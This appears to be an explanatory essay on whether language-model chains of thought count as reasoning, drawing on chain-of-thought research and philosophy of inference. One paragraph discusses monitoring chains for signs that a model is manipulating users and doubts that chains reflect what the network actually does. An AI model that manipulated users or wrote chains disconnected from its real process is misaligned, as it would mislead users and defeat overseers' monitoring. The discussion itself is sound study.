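# Whether Step-by-Step Text Produced Without Aiming at Correctness Counts as Reasoning

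## What is the question, and how does a language model come to write out steps?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Since 2022 it has become common for these programs to write out intermediate steps before answering, and the steps read like a person working through a problem. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether producing such steps is a way of reasoning. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone or anything can reason, or calculate, without trying to get the right result.

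Simple arithmetic is enough to introduce the problem. The lines below give the product of 47 and 36 by splitting 36 into 30 and 6.

47 × 30 = 1410  
47 × 6 = 282  
1410 + 282 = 1692

Suppose that exactly these lines come from five sources. A pupil writes them because she wants the answer for her homework. An actor playing a schoolmaster chalks them up on stage because they are in his script. A decorator paints them on a café wall, copying the shapes from a photograph, because the owner likes how old exercise books look. A calculator prints them because its makers designed it to show its working. A language model writes them after a user types "What is 47 × 36?"

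The marks alone don't distinguish the five cases, which differ in what would count as a mistake. If the pupil had written 272 for 47 × 6, she would have failed at what she was trying to do, and she would have wanted to correct the error once she noticed it. If the actor's script had contained 272, his mistake would have been to say 282, even though that is the correct product. For the decorator, a badly spaced 8 is a worse fault than a wrong sum. The calculator has no aims, but it would be faulty if it printed 272, because its makers built it to give correct products. The language model is harder to place. Its makers may well have rewarded correct answers during training, but it is unclear whether that gives the model anything like the pupil's aim.

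Most people would say that, of the five, the pupil calculated and the decorator did not. They also readily say that a calculator calculates. The actor may be an excellent mathematician who is thinking about his next entrance, so lack of ability can't be what separates him from the pupil. The general question is whether written steps count as computing or reasoning when nothing in the process that produces them aims at getting them right.

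### The argument, the process and the record

The question as put combines three things. The first is the argument on the page, a series of statements in which some support others. Anyone who knows arithmetic can check it without knowing who wrote it, and by this measure the five texts are equally good. A parent could teach a child the method from the café wall. The second is the process that produced the text, which is whatever happened in the pupil's head, the calculator's circuits or the decorator's arm. The third is the record of that process that the text may provide, as a ship's log does of a voyage, and such a record can be false.

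Even for the pupil, argument, process and record don't always go together. She may have got 1692 from a friend and filled in the lines afterwards because her teacher takes off marks for missing working. The argument is then correct, but it is a fabricated account of how she reached the answer. Or she may do the whole sum in her head and write down only 1692, which leaves hardly any record of the process. The painted wall doesn't record any calculation by the decorator, though it may accurately record what some other child did decades ago, if the photograph shows a real exercise book. So someone who says that a model's "reasoning was correct" could mean that the lines follow from one another, that the model went through a good process, or that the lines report the process truthfully. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another.

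Correct steps are also different from a correct answer. Suppose a writer works out 47 × 36 as 47 × 30 = 1400, 47 × 6 = 292, and 1400 + 292 = 1692. Both products are wrong, but the errors cancel and the answer is right. Another writer might get both products right and then add them incorrectly to get 1682. A test that marks only final answers therefore does not measure whether the steps are correct.

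In philosophy, an attitude is a mental state towards some content, such as believing that 47 × 6 is 282 or intending to finish the sum. An inference is a move from things one accepts to a further thing that one accepts because of them, though philosophers disagree about how much that "because" requires. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022), a survey of the early research, gives a stock example: all mammals have kidneys, all whales are mammals, therefore all whales have kidneys. Validity is a property of the argument itself, so an argument on the café wall can be valid, whereas philosophers usually take attitudes and inferences to require a thinker.

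Everyday definitions of reasoning don't settle which of these matters. Huang and Chang's survey defines it as thinking about something logically and systematically, using evidence and past experience, to reach a conclusion or decision. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay on the dispute, describes it as arriving at a sound conclusion by linking steps that follow logically from each other. The decorator doesn't meet the survey's definition, because he wasn't thinking about the sum. But applying that definition to a language model requires knowing whether the model thinks, which is the point in dispute. The essay's description emphasizes the steps more. The steps on the café wall are linked and lead to a sound conclusion, so only the word "arriving" excludes the decorator.

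### How the steps get written

A language model does not handle words or numbers directly. Its makers fix a vocabulary of tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and the program turns every text into a sequence of them. Its basic operation is next-token prediction: given the tokens so far, it computes for each token in the vocabulary the probability that this one comes next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write this as

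P(token_i | token_1, token_2, …, token_{i−1}).

After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" the highest probability. After "47 × 6 =", it should give a high probability to whatever token begins "282".

The probabilities come from a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. During pretraining, engineers run the network over text from websites, books and other sources, often trillions of words in total. An algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Engineers don't program in rules for tasks such as multiplication. The pretrained network is good at continuing text but poor at following instructions, so posttraining then trains it on examples of suitable replies and on people's rankings of its own replies.

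The program writes by picking a token (the most probable one, or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities), adding it to the sequence and running the network again on the longer sequence. Once the model has written 47 × 30 = 1410, those tokens are part of the input from which it computes what comes next. The written steps can therefore be part of the calculation as well as a record of it, as they are for a pupil who looks back at the line above. Only experiments can show how much the network actually uses the earlier lines.

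Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model cannot be reasoning because it merely predicts tokens. Posttraining optimizes the network for other things besides prediction, and even if it didn't, the training objective wouldn't fully describe what the system does. This objection seems right, but it only removes one quick argument against reasoning in language models and doesn't show that they reason.

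At first, language models wrote out steps only when someone got them to. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a few worked examples were enough. Before each new question, they placed eight sample questions with answers written out in steps, including one about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The model then wrote out steps for the new question, with no change to its weights. On GSM8K, a standard set of arithmetic word problems, the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model rose from 17.9% with plain question-and-answer examples to 56.9% with worked ones. Most models with fewer than 10 billion weights did worse with the worked examples, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. This work introduced the name "chain of thought" for the intermediate steps a model writes before its final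 answer, which many researchers also call a trace.

To find out what was helping, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps, which gave it the extra length without the words. In another variant, the model wrote the steps after the answer. Neither variant did noticeably better than the plain examples, and they took this as a sign that writing out the steps in words before the answer accounted for some of the improvement. Later experiments on other models have complicated that conclusion.

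They also read 50 chains that ended in a right answer and 50 that ended in a wrong one, all written by another Google model, LaMDA. Of the chains with right answers, 48 were correct throughout and 2 reached the answer by coincidence. Of those with wrong answers, 23 were almost correct, with only a minor slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step. In this small sample from a single 2022 model, a right answer was a fairly good sign that the steps were right, but a wrong answer was a much poorer sign that they were badly wrong.

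A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They followed the question with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. Then they gave it the question, the steps it had written and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and took the answer from what came next. With one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of multi-step arithmetic problems and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. On a set of commonsense questions, however, accuracy fell slightly.

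Both titles contain a claim about reasoning. Wei and colleagues were more careful in the body of their paper. They left open whether the network was actually reasoning, and explained that they chose "chain of thought" because the text mimics a step-by-step thought process.

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model that writes out steps without the user asking for them. It was the first of what people now call reasoning models. OpenAI trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a program makes many attempts at a task and the training strengthens whatever led to reward. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved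 12%.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give a fuller public account of how such training can go. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, took a pretrained model and gave it a template that asked for a reasoning process first and an answer second. The reward depended only on the final answer and the layout, not on the content of the steps. During training, the model's score on the same mathematics examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and began to include passages where the model broke off with a "wait" and went back over earlier lines. The chains were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained the successor, DeepSeek-R1, to sound more natural by adding thousands of examples of thinking in a conversational, human-like style.

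### What the models achieve, and who reads the steps

By late 2026, research mathematics had become a more interesting test of language models than school examinations. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he published about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, which is more than any person could read. A small core program in Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the check and declared "full confidence" in the proof a day later.

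The news reports successes like this without counting the failures. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports a trial from May that used a fixed list of 353 open problems from the collection that goes back to the mathematician Paul Erdős. The best system settled 9 of them. That system also relied on Lean because, according to the paper, language models alone are too unreliable for mathematical research.

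A Lean check tests only the argument, so its result does not depend on who or what wrote the code. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, provided the code states the right theorem, but many readers want more from a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean version. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the paper and the Lean code do not match. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the result holds is therefore studying a different argument from the one that was checked.

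Outside mathematics and programming, there is often no checker, so people rely on the written steps instead. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that people want the right answer for the right reason, because otherwise they cannot trust the system on the next problem. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI finds it more productive to ask what the models can do than to argue over how they do it. His view is easier to accept when someone can verify the result.

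The steps can also be used to monitor a model, and for that purpose their correctness hardly matters. When OpenAI launched o1, it wrote that it might one day monitor the chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating a user, on the assumption that the chain was "faithful and legible". It showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw text, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since begun withholding raw chains too. Even correct steps are no use for monitoring if they have little to do with what went on in the network, and some researchers doubt that the two are closely connected.

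## What does it mean to define an activity by what counts as doing it successfully?

The pupil and the decorator wrote the same lines, but only the pupil calculated 47 × 36. One possible explanation is that a standard of success is part of what calculating is, and that the pupil is tied to that standard in a way the decorator isn't. Philosophers have developed this kind of explanation for objects such as knives and houses, and for activities such as building, acting and reasoning.

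### Kinds that settle what counts as good

In 2008, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson used the term "goodness-fixing kind" for a kind where what it is to belong to the kind settles what counts as a good member. Knives are an example, since anyone who knows what knives are knows roughly what it takes for something to be good simply as a knife. A pebble can be good for skimming or for holding a door open, but it can't be good simply as a pebble.

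In *What is Reasoning?*, McHugh and Way (2017) borrow the term "goodness-fixing kind" and use it to define a narrower one, "functional kind". A functional kind is a goodness-fixing kind that has, by its nature, a function, point or aim, which helps set the standard for being a good member of that kind. Knives are for cutting, so a good knife cuts well. Activities can also form functional kinds. House-building aims to provide shelter, and that aim helps determine what counts as building a house well. Both descriptions are oversimplified, as McHugh and Way admit, but they illustrate the idea.

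Thomson thought that some goodness-fixing kinds, such as tigers and beefsteak tomatoes, were not functional. McHugh and Way doubt that anything can be good simply as a tiger. If it can, they think, the standard comes from what it takes for an organism to flourish. Activities don't flourish, so if calculating is a goodness-fixing kind, its standard more plausibly comes from a point or an aim. Philosophers call an aim constitutive of an activity when the activity would not be what it is without that aim.

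### Room for doing it badly

A definition of this sort can easily exclude too much. If calculating meant getting the right product, a pupil who wrote 272 for 47 × 6 would not have calculated at all, even badly. Such a definition has to allow a standard to apply to something that fails to meet it, which Lindeman (2017) calls "violability" in *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds*. She takes an example of the problem from Peter Railton. A chemist who finds that a piece of metal has atomic number 82 has found lead rather than defective gold, because nothing with that atomic number counts as gold.

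Christine Korsgaard, who has done much to develop the idea of constitutive standards, uses the example of a house in *Self-Constitution* (2009). Pauer-Studer (2017) explains in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action* that the parts of a house must fit together so that it can give shelter, but a builder can still put them together shabbily. A builder who leaves gaps under the roof has built a bad house, but one who leaves out the roof and the walls hasn't built a house. In a later article, Korsgaard writes that an object must meet its standard "at least to some extent" to be the kind of object it is. Paul Katsafanas, another defender of constitutive standards, counts both a plywood shack in a forest and a stone house that will last for centuries as houses because both reach the minimum.

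Lindeman objects that requiring members of a kind to meet a minimum standard wrongly excludes very bad ones. A colleague once told her that some coffee was so bad it wasn't even coffee, but she still maintains that it was. She also points out that people can be better or worse spouses, though being a spouse doesn't seem to require being a minimally good one.

For calculation, a minimum standard seems to exclude some people who are calculating and include some who aren't, at least if it measures only the written lines. A beginner who got every line wrong would not count as calculating, while the decorator would pass easily. McHugh and Way allow for failure by holding that an aim can regulate what people do even when they serve it badly. The beginner is then calculating because she is trying to get the product right, and the decorator isn't calculating, even if his lines are correct, because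 he doesn't have that aim.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle drew a related distinction between task verbs and achievement verbs. "Treat", "hunt" and "look" are task verbs, and a doctor can treat a patient without healing him. "Heal", "find" and "see" are achievement verbs, which imply a successful result in addition to the activity. "Calculate" and "reason" behave mostly like task verbs, since people can calculate wrongly and reason badly. "Prove" is an achievement verb, because a proof that fails hasn't proved anything.

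Ryle also noticed that an achievement can come without the task, as when someone finds a coin without having looked for one. The correctness of written steps is also a kind of success, so it doesn't imply that whoever or whatever produced them was trying to get them right.

### Chess and house-building

An activity can have a point that the person doing it doesn't share. In McHugh and Way's example, the point of chess is to checkmate the opponent, which makes some moves good and others bad. The game's conventions set this point, just as they set how the pieces move. People choose to be judged by this standard when they sit down to play, but they don't have to try to meet it. A father who lets his daughter win is still playing chess with her, and his blunders are still bad moves.

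On their account, by contrast, an activity counts as intentional house-building only if the aim of providing shelter regulates it. Suppose a film crew puts up four walls and a roof because a scene needs a cottage in the background. The structure might keep the rain out, but the crew wasn't building a house, since nothing they did depended on whether it would. *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics* presents a similar thought from *Self-Constitution* as a limit on what a person can try to do: nobody can try to build a house without trying to build something that can provide shelter.

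Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, suggests in passing that the aim of playing chess is to make legal moves with the ultimate goal of checkmate. Taken strictly, this would mean that the indulgent father isn't playing. That seems wrong, so McHugh and Way's description of chess is better. Players have much more freedom to ignore the point of the game than to ignore its rules. Pauer-Studer observes that if a player moves a pawn sideways once, her opponent corrects her and the game goes on, but if she keeps doing it, the opponent will eventually conclude that she has given up playing chess.

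McHugh and Way think that reasoning resembles house-building in this respect. If calculation is like chess, someone could calculate without caring about the result, provided she had entered into the activity and followed its rules, but she could not if calculation is like house-building.

### Four ways of being tied to a standard

McHugh and Way add knives and hearts to the examples of chess and house-building. A knife's function is to cut because people design knives to cut, and a heart's function is to pump blood because, roughly, natural selection favoured hearts that pumped it. Neither a knife nor a heart tries to do anything. Together, the examples suggest four ways a person, thing or process can relate to a standard.

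An *external standard* is a measure of success that applies to an activity whether or not the performer tries to meet it. Checkmate is an external standard for a father who is letting his child win at chess. We learn little about an activity from the fact that an external standard applies to it. A teacher could grade a shopping list as a poem, for example, but the grade wouldn't help explain why anyone wrote the list.

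A *function* is an effect that something was designed or selected to produce, whether or not the thing represents that effect. A thing with a function can malfunction, which gives people a reason to repair it. A photograph of a calculator's display can show a wrong answer, but that doesn't make the photograph faulty.

A process has a *regulating aim* when it is sensitive to whether it is succeeding and corrects itself when it begins to go wrong. A builder shows such an aim when he notices a leak and moves a tile, even if he does so out of habit while talking about football.

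A *represented aim* is a goal that an agent has in mind and sees its action as a means of achieving. The builder has one when he thinks about how to keep the rain out and decides that steeper rafters would do it.

McHugh and Way separate the last two because, if every aim worked through a belief about means and ends followed by reasoning to a decision, reasoning with an aim would need earlier reasoning to get started. They argue that agents can be sensitive to a condition without representing that it holds. Someone carrying out an intention, for instance, is following an aim but doesn't always have to work out a further means to it. The pupil's arithmetic contains both cases. Her end is to get the right answer to her homework, and she has that in view. When she writes 42 for 7 × 6, she probably isn't thinking of it as a means to anything, but she would stop if it looked wrong.

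An example from the philosopher Paul Boghossian shows the difference between having an aim and being judged by an external standard. His rule is "Answer any email that calls for an answer immediately upon receipt". Someone who follows this rule but overlooks a message has failed at what she was trying to do. A colleague who never adopted the rule may violate it every day without failing at anything she was trying to do.

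The table below applies the four relations to the pupil, actor, decorator and calculator from the opening example. The standard in each case is correct arithmetic.

| | External standard | Function | Regulating aim | Represented aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupil | Yes | Yes, through her method | Yes | Yes |
| Actor | Yes | No | No | No |
| Decorator | Yes | No | No | No |
| Calculator | Yes | Yes | No, in an ordinary model | No |

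The first column is the same for all of them, because arithmetic applies to every line. Under "function", the pupil gets a "yes" because people developed and taught the method of splitting 36 into 30 and 6 to give correct products. The actor and the decorator have aims and correct themselves, but only to match the script and the photograph, including any mistakes in them. An ordinary calculator doesn't recheck a result that looks odd. A machine that checked its results and repeated any calculation that failed the check would be closer to having a regulating aim.

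A process could aim at a correct answer without aiming to get each step right, or the reverse. The pupil who got 1692 from a friend wanted a correct answer, but she filled in the lines only to satisfy her teacher, and wrong lines might have done that just as well.

### Getting it wrong on purpose

Deliberate errors are a useful test of these distinctions. Suppose a bookkeeper wants to cheat a client and writes 272 for 47 × 6, so that the total comes out ten too low. To cheat by that amount he has to know the true product, so he works it out in his head, aiming for the correct result, and then writes down a different number. The written line is wrong by the external standard, and someone who saw only the page would probably take it for a slip. But he hasn't failed at what he was trying to do, and pointing out the mistake won't help him. His mental arithmetic was calculation, even though the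 line he wrote was part of a fraud.

Sabotaging a house is a less clear case. According to Katsafanas, a builder must aim at something that meets at least the minimum standard for being a house. A dishonest builder who wants the roof to hold until the sale goes through may well satisfy this condition, but one who wants it to collapse on the first night seems not to. Some cases in between will be impossible to decide, and the same is probably true of calculation.

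A teacher who demonstrates a mistake has yet another aim, which is to reproduce a particular error accurately. Suppose she uses 47 × 6 to show her class what happens when someone forgets to carry. She multiplies 7 by 6, writes the 2 and leaves out the 4. Then she multiplies 4 by 6 and writes 24 in front of the 2, which gives 242. If she absent-mindedly carried the 4 and wrote 282, the product would be right but her demonstration would have failed. Still, it would be too strong to say that she isn't calculating, because she has to multiply the single digits correctly.

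The hardest case for the definition of a regulating aim is a player who has taken a bribe to lose a game. She looks for the strong moves in order to avoid them, and if she notices that she is about to win by accident, she changes her play to prevent it. Her play is highly sensitive to success, but she uses that sensitivity to steer towards defeat. Sensitivity to success is therefore not enough for a regulating aim at success. Evidence that a person or a machine can tell right steps from wrong ones does not show whether they use that ability to get the steps right.

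The player's case also shows how much it matters whether calculation is more like chess or house-building. She is playing chess, because she accepts its rules and has agreed to be judged by its standard. If calculation is like chess, the bookkeeper's written line might count as deliberately bad calculation, but if it is like house-building, the line is only something he wrote after calculating. The second description seems more natural, though ordinary usage isn't precise enough to rule out the first.

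### Why should the missing aim matter?

Suppose calculating does require aiming at the right result. The café owner could accept this and reply that her wall still shows 1692. David Enoch raised an objection of this form in 2006 against constitutivism, the view that the requirements of rationality and morality come from the nature of agency. Korsgaard, for example, holds that to act is to constitute oneself as a unified agent. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very similar to an agent but doesn't aim to constitute himself this way and is content not to. In a passage Ferrero quotes, the shmagent tells Korsgaard, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like", and asks why he should be an agent. Enoch thinks similar reasons count against deriving the standards for belief from the nature of belief.

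Ferrero concedes the point for chess. The rules bind only those who have a good enough reason to play, and the rules themselves don't supply one. He thinks agency is different because people can't step outside it to ask whether they have a reason to take part. Playing chess, building houses and every other pursuit are already exercises of agency. So is wondering whether there is any reason to be an agent, since weighing reasons is what agents do. Even someone who decides to make herself fall asleep, and so to stop acting for a while, exercises her agency in deciding. On his view, a shmagent who argues with Korsgaard is therefore already an agent.

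Other defenders don't rely on this reply. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a further reason to be an agent. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides are mistaken about where agency's norm gets its authority, and therefore overestimate the objection.

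Ferrero's reply is persuasive about people who argue, but it helps little with the café wall. He accepts that things utterly indifferent to agency can exist. Multiplication isn't inescapable, since people can give it up as they can give up chess. Reasoning may be more like agency, because a person who asks whether to reason seems to be reasoning already. But that would show only that the person who asks can't opt out of reasoning, not what is lacking in something that never asks.

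Enoch's objection also does not refute the definitions. His shmagent agrees that he isn't an agent and denies only that this gives him a reason to change. Similarly, calculating could have a constitutive aim even if nobody had a reason to prefer calculation to a good copy of it.

Whether the difference matters in practice depends on what the aim does. Someone who needs the product of 47 and 38 tomorrow can usefully ask the pupil but not the decorator. However, a well-made calculator would be quicker than the pupil and less likely to make a mistake, so a user who only wants products may be better off with it, even though it has no regulating aim. The pupil has the advantage if something goes wrong, because she may notice an odd result and try again, whereas an ordinary calculator with a fault will keep giving wrong products until someone notices.

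## What separates an inference from one thought merely following another?

The pupil writes 1692 because of the two products above it. The actor also says "1692" after the two products, and saying them may bring the next line to his mind. So one thought or line can cause another without the second being inferred from the first. An aim at correctness might explain the difference, but many philosophers have tried to explain it in other ways.

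Boghossian describes a habitually depressed man who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he doesn't infer one from the other. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies borrows a case from John Turri in which Wilt believes that the lettuce has wilted. A malfunction in Wilt's brain makes this belief cause him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season, but the lettuce isn't his reason for the prediction.

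Siegel's *Inference without Reckoning* gives everyday examples of one thought merely following another. Someone thinks that sixteen people fit in the room, and the rhythm of the words leads her to think "sixteen days till the next full moon". Someone else notices that it is getting dark and remembers to buy lightbulbs, because he associates darkness with light. The actor's lines are more like these thoughts than like the pupil's, because each line brings up the next through the order in which he learned them.

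### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, characterized inferring as making a judgement because one is aware that other truths justify it. Valaris explains in *What Reasoning Might Be* that this is too narrow as it stands, because people also infer from false premises and draw conclusions that their premises don't support.

In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) gives an everyday example. One morning he recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. Under his taking condition, which amends an idea of Frege's, a thinker infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason.

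Taking premises to support a conclusion is a demanding requirement. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, explain that it means representing the premises as supporting the conclusion, whether in a belief, an intuition or some other attitude. Treating them as if they supported it is not enough. A child who climbs onto a branch treats it as strong, but she may not have thought about its strength.

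Boghossian's main reason for the condition is that reasoning is something people do with an aim, which he describes as working out what follows from their beliefs. Taking the premises to support a conclusion gives them a view about how to achieve that aim, so the condition is not a complete alternative to explaining inference by an aim. The condition is also meant to explain why we hold people responsible for their reasoning. Valaris compares a person who misreads someone's facial expression with a person who draws a bad inference. The first mistake is like a perceptual illusion, but we may criticize the second person as hasty or biased.

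Another argument for the taking condition concerns remarks such as "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain doesn't support that conclusion." In *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, Hlobil argues that any good account must explain why it is irrational, or even impossible, to infer something while judging the inference to be bad. The taking condition offers an explanation, because the speaker would be contradicting what she takes to be the case. McHugh and Way reply that a state of mind can be irrational without containing contradictory beliefs. It is just as irrational to believe something while believing there is no reason to believe it. This can't be because every belief comes with a second belief about the reasons for it, since the second would need a third, and so on.

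The pupil meets the taking condition if she writes 1692 because she takes the two products to support that total. The actor doesn't meet it even if he notices that the sum is right, since he would have said the line anyway. The calculator has no attitudes, so it can't take anything to support anything. A language model would need an attitude toward the support that some of its lines give to others, as well as toward the content of those lines.

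### Carroll's regress

In 1895 Lewis Carroll, a logician and the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, published a short dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. Its point is easy to see with Boghossian's example, which has the form logicians call modus ponens: p; if p then q; therefore q.

(1) It rained last night.  
(2) If it rained last night, then the streets are wet.  
(3) The streets are wet.

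Suppose the tortoise accepts (1) and (2) but asks why it should accept (3). Achilles replies that (3) must be true if (1) and (2) are. The tortoise agrees, and adds this to its list of premises:

(4) If (1) and (2) are true, then (3) is true.

It now accepts (1), (2) and (4), and still asks why it should accept (3). Achilles can only point out that (3) must be true if those three are, so the tortoise adds another premise:

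(5) If (1), (2) and (4) are true, then (3) is true.

The list of premises can grow forever without the tortoise ever drawing the conclusion. To draw a conclusion, a thinker has to do something other than accept another premise.

The regress threatens the taking condition because a belief that (1) and (2) support (3) looks very much like (4). If the belief serves as a further premise, the condition applies again to the larger set of premises, and the thinker needs another belief about what that set supports. In later work Boghossian suggested that taking is an intuition, a conscious impression that the premises support the conclusion. Unlike a belief, an intuition doesn't need a justification of its own. But Smithies points out that the thinker still has to combine "p supports q" with "p" to get "q", which looks like another inference.

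Boghossian replies that people can act on conditional attitudes without inferring anything. For example, a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left simply hits one when it does. Smithies isn't convinced. The player hits a backhand because he believes the ball is coming to his left, so he too seems to combine a conditional attitude with a belief that its condition holds, though too quickly to think it through.

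Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If the thinker takes all steps of a certain form to be good, she has to work out that this step has that form, which requires an inference. If she instead takes this particular step to be good, she must have derived that judgment from something more general, since people can make an unlimited number of new inferences of the same form. Deriving it again requires an inference. Moving the process into unconscious parts of the brain doesn't help, because they can't complete an infinite series of inferences either.

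### Drawing a conclusion for a reason

Wright concludes that thinking must at some point go from premises to a conclusion without any further state of approving the move. Once we accept this, he sees no good reason to deny that such moves are inferences. He proposes that a thinker infers q from some premises when she accepts the premises, comes to accept q, and does so for the reason that she accepts the premises.

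Wright compares inference with ordinary action. A woman wants a beer, believes there is a six-pack in the fridge and goes to the kitchen. Her desire and belief are her reasons for going, and she doesn't also need to think that they are good reasons. She isn't following a rule that she should do what she believes will satisfy her desires, either. But if she regularly failed to do such things when nothing prevented her, we would lose our grounds for saying she had those beliefs and desires. Wright thinks basic rules of inference are likewise norms that people must broadly meet to have thoughts, and that people can meet them without consulting them.

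However, people repeatedly make some invalid inferences. They reason that if it rained, the streets are wet, and it didn't rain, so the streets are dry. This pattern can't be a norm people must meet in order to think, and Wright admits that he hasn't explained what makes it an inference. Hlobil also complains that Wright doesn't explain what acting for a reason is, and so doesn't explain why it is irrational to draw an inference one judges to be bad.

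Even so, the other arguments against the taking condition are strong. Smithies argues that a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to have inferred who is there, although she probably has no concept of one thing supporting another. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, describes an experiment by the psychologist Josep Call that suggests something similar about great apes. An ape sees a reward go behind a screen that hides two cups, but can't see which cup it goes into. The experimenter then removes the screen and shows that one cup is empty. Many apes choose the other cup without checking it first. This looks like reasoning from "this cup or that one" and "not this one" to "that one", though the apes may be updating a mental picture instead.

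Adults also draw conclusions without knowing what they are responding to. In one of Siegel's examples, someone in a post office queue comes to think that the clerk is kind, unaware that she is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, expression and way of handling packages. How good her conclusion is depends on how good these grounds are, and Siegel regards this dependence as a mark of inference. Valaris groups similar judgements about people's emotions with perception, so the two disagree about which cases an account of inference must cover.

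The taking condition doesn't exclude all the cases that motivated it. Smithies imagines that the depressed man mistakenly takes his having fun to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering. This state then makes him believe, by mere association, that he is the King of Spain, which he surely hasn't inferred. If the same state led him, again by association, to believe that the world is full of suffering, he would satisfy the condition without having inferred anything. Whether he infers the conclusion depends on how his thoughts cause it, and adding another thought doesn't determine how they do.

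Melis warns that philosophers who drop the condition risk describing inference as something that merely happens to people. Drawing a conclusion often feels like something we do and can answer for. Smithies thinks we hold adults responsible because they can reflect on their reasons, even if they often don't. McHugh and Way keep a weaker condition, on which inferring commits a thinker to the claim that her premises support her conclusion. She can have this commitment without having thought about it, just as believing something commits her to consequences she has never considered.

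On Wright's proposal, the pupil infers the total because her reason for accepting it is that she accepts the two products. The actor may accept all three lines, but his reason for saying the third is that it comes next in the script. The calculator accepts nothing, so it doesn't infer. Wright and Siegel ask less of a reasoner than Boghossian does, but a language model would still need attitudes, or at least mental states that carry information, and one of these would have to be its reason for the next.

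### Following a rule and merely conforming to it

John Broome, in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), describes reasoning as an operation on the contents of attitudes. In a passage that Siegel quotes, he says that a person's conscious attitudes to some premises cause her to acquire an attitude to a conclusion. She constructs the conclusion from the contents of the premises by following a rule, such as "From p and (if p then q), to derive q". In the rain example, the person operates on what she believes about the weather and the streets and acquires a new belief about the streets, without having to think about her beliefs themselves.

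The answer then depends on what it is to follow a rule. A person can conform to a rule by accident, or without having heard of it, as when a colleague happens to answer every email at once. According to Hlobil, Broome holds that a person who follows a rule is disposed to act in a certain way and for that way of acting to seem right to her relative to the rule. Her settled dispositions determine which rule she is following, in the sense that the act would generally seem right to her if she checked several times.

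Boghossian thinks that no dispositional account of rule-following can succeed, and prefers to treat rule-following as unanalyzable. Hlobil objects that things can seem right to people who know that they aren't. Two lines in a visual illusion may still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and this isn't irrational. So the fact that a step seems right doesn't explain why it is irrational to take it while judging it to be bad. Valaris doubts that "to derive q" can mean anything except coming to believe q by reasoning, in which case the rule is about the thinker's beliefs after all. McHugh and Way also give counterexamples in which people operate on contents by following a rule but don't seem to be reasoning.

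Broome's description fits the pupil if she consciously works from the products to the total and the step seems right to her by the rules of addition. The actor follows a rule too, roughly "say the next line in the script", but he doesn't work out 1692 from the two products. The calculator conforms to the rules of addition, but nothing seems right or wrong to it. Since Broome requires conscious attitudes, his account is one of the hardest for a language model to satisfy.

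In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Wilfrid Sellars described a case between conforming to a rule and following one. The turns and wiggles of a bee's dance form a complex pattern. The bee doesn't think of the pattern or intend to produce it, but the movements fit together because natural selection favoured bees that danced this way. Sellars called this pattern-governed behaviour, meaning behaviour that occurs because of the pattern even though the one producing it isn't trying to follow a rule.

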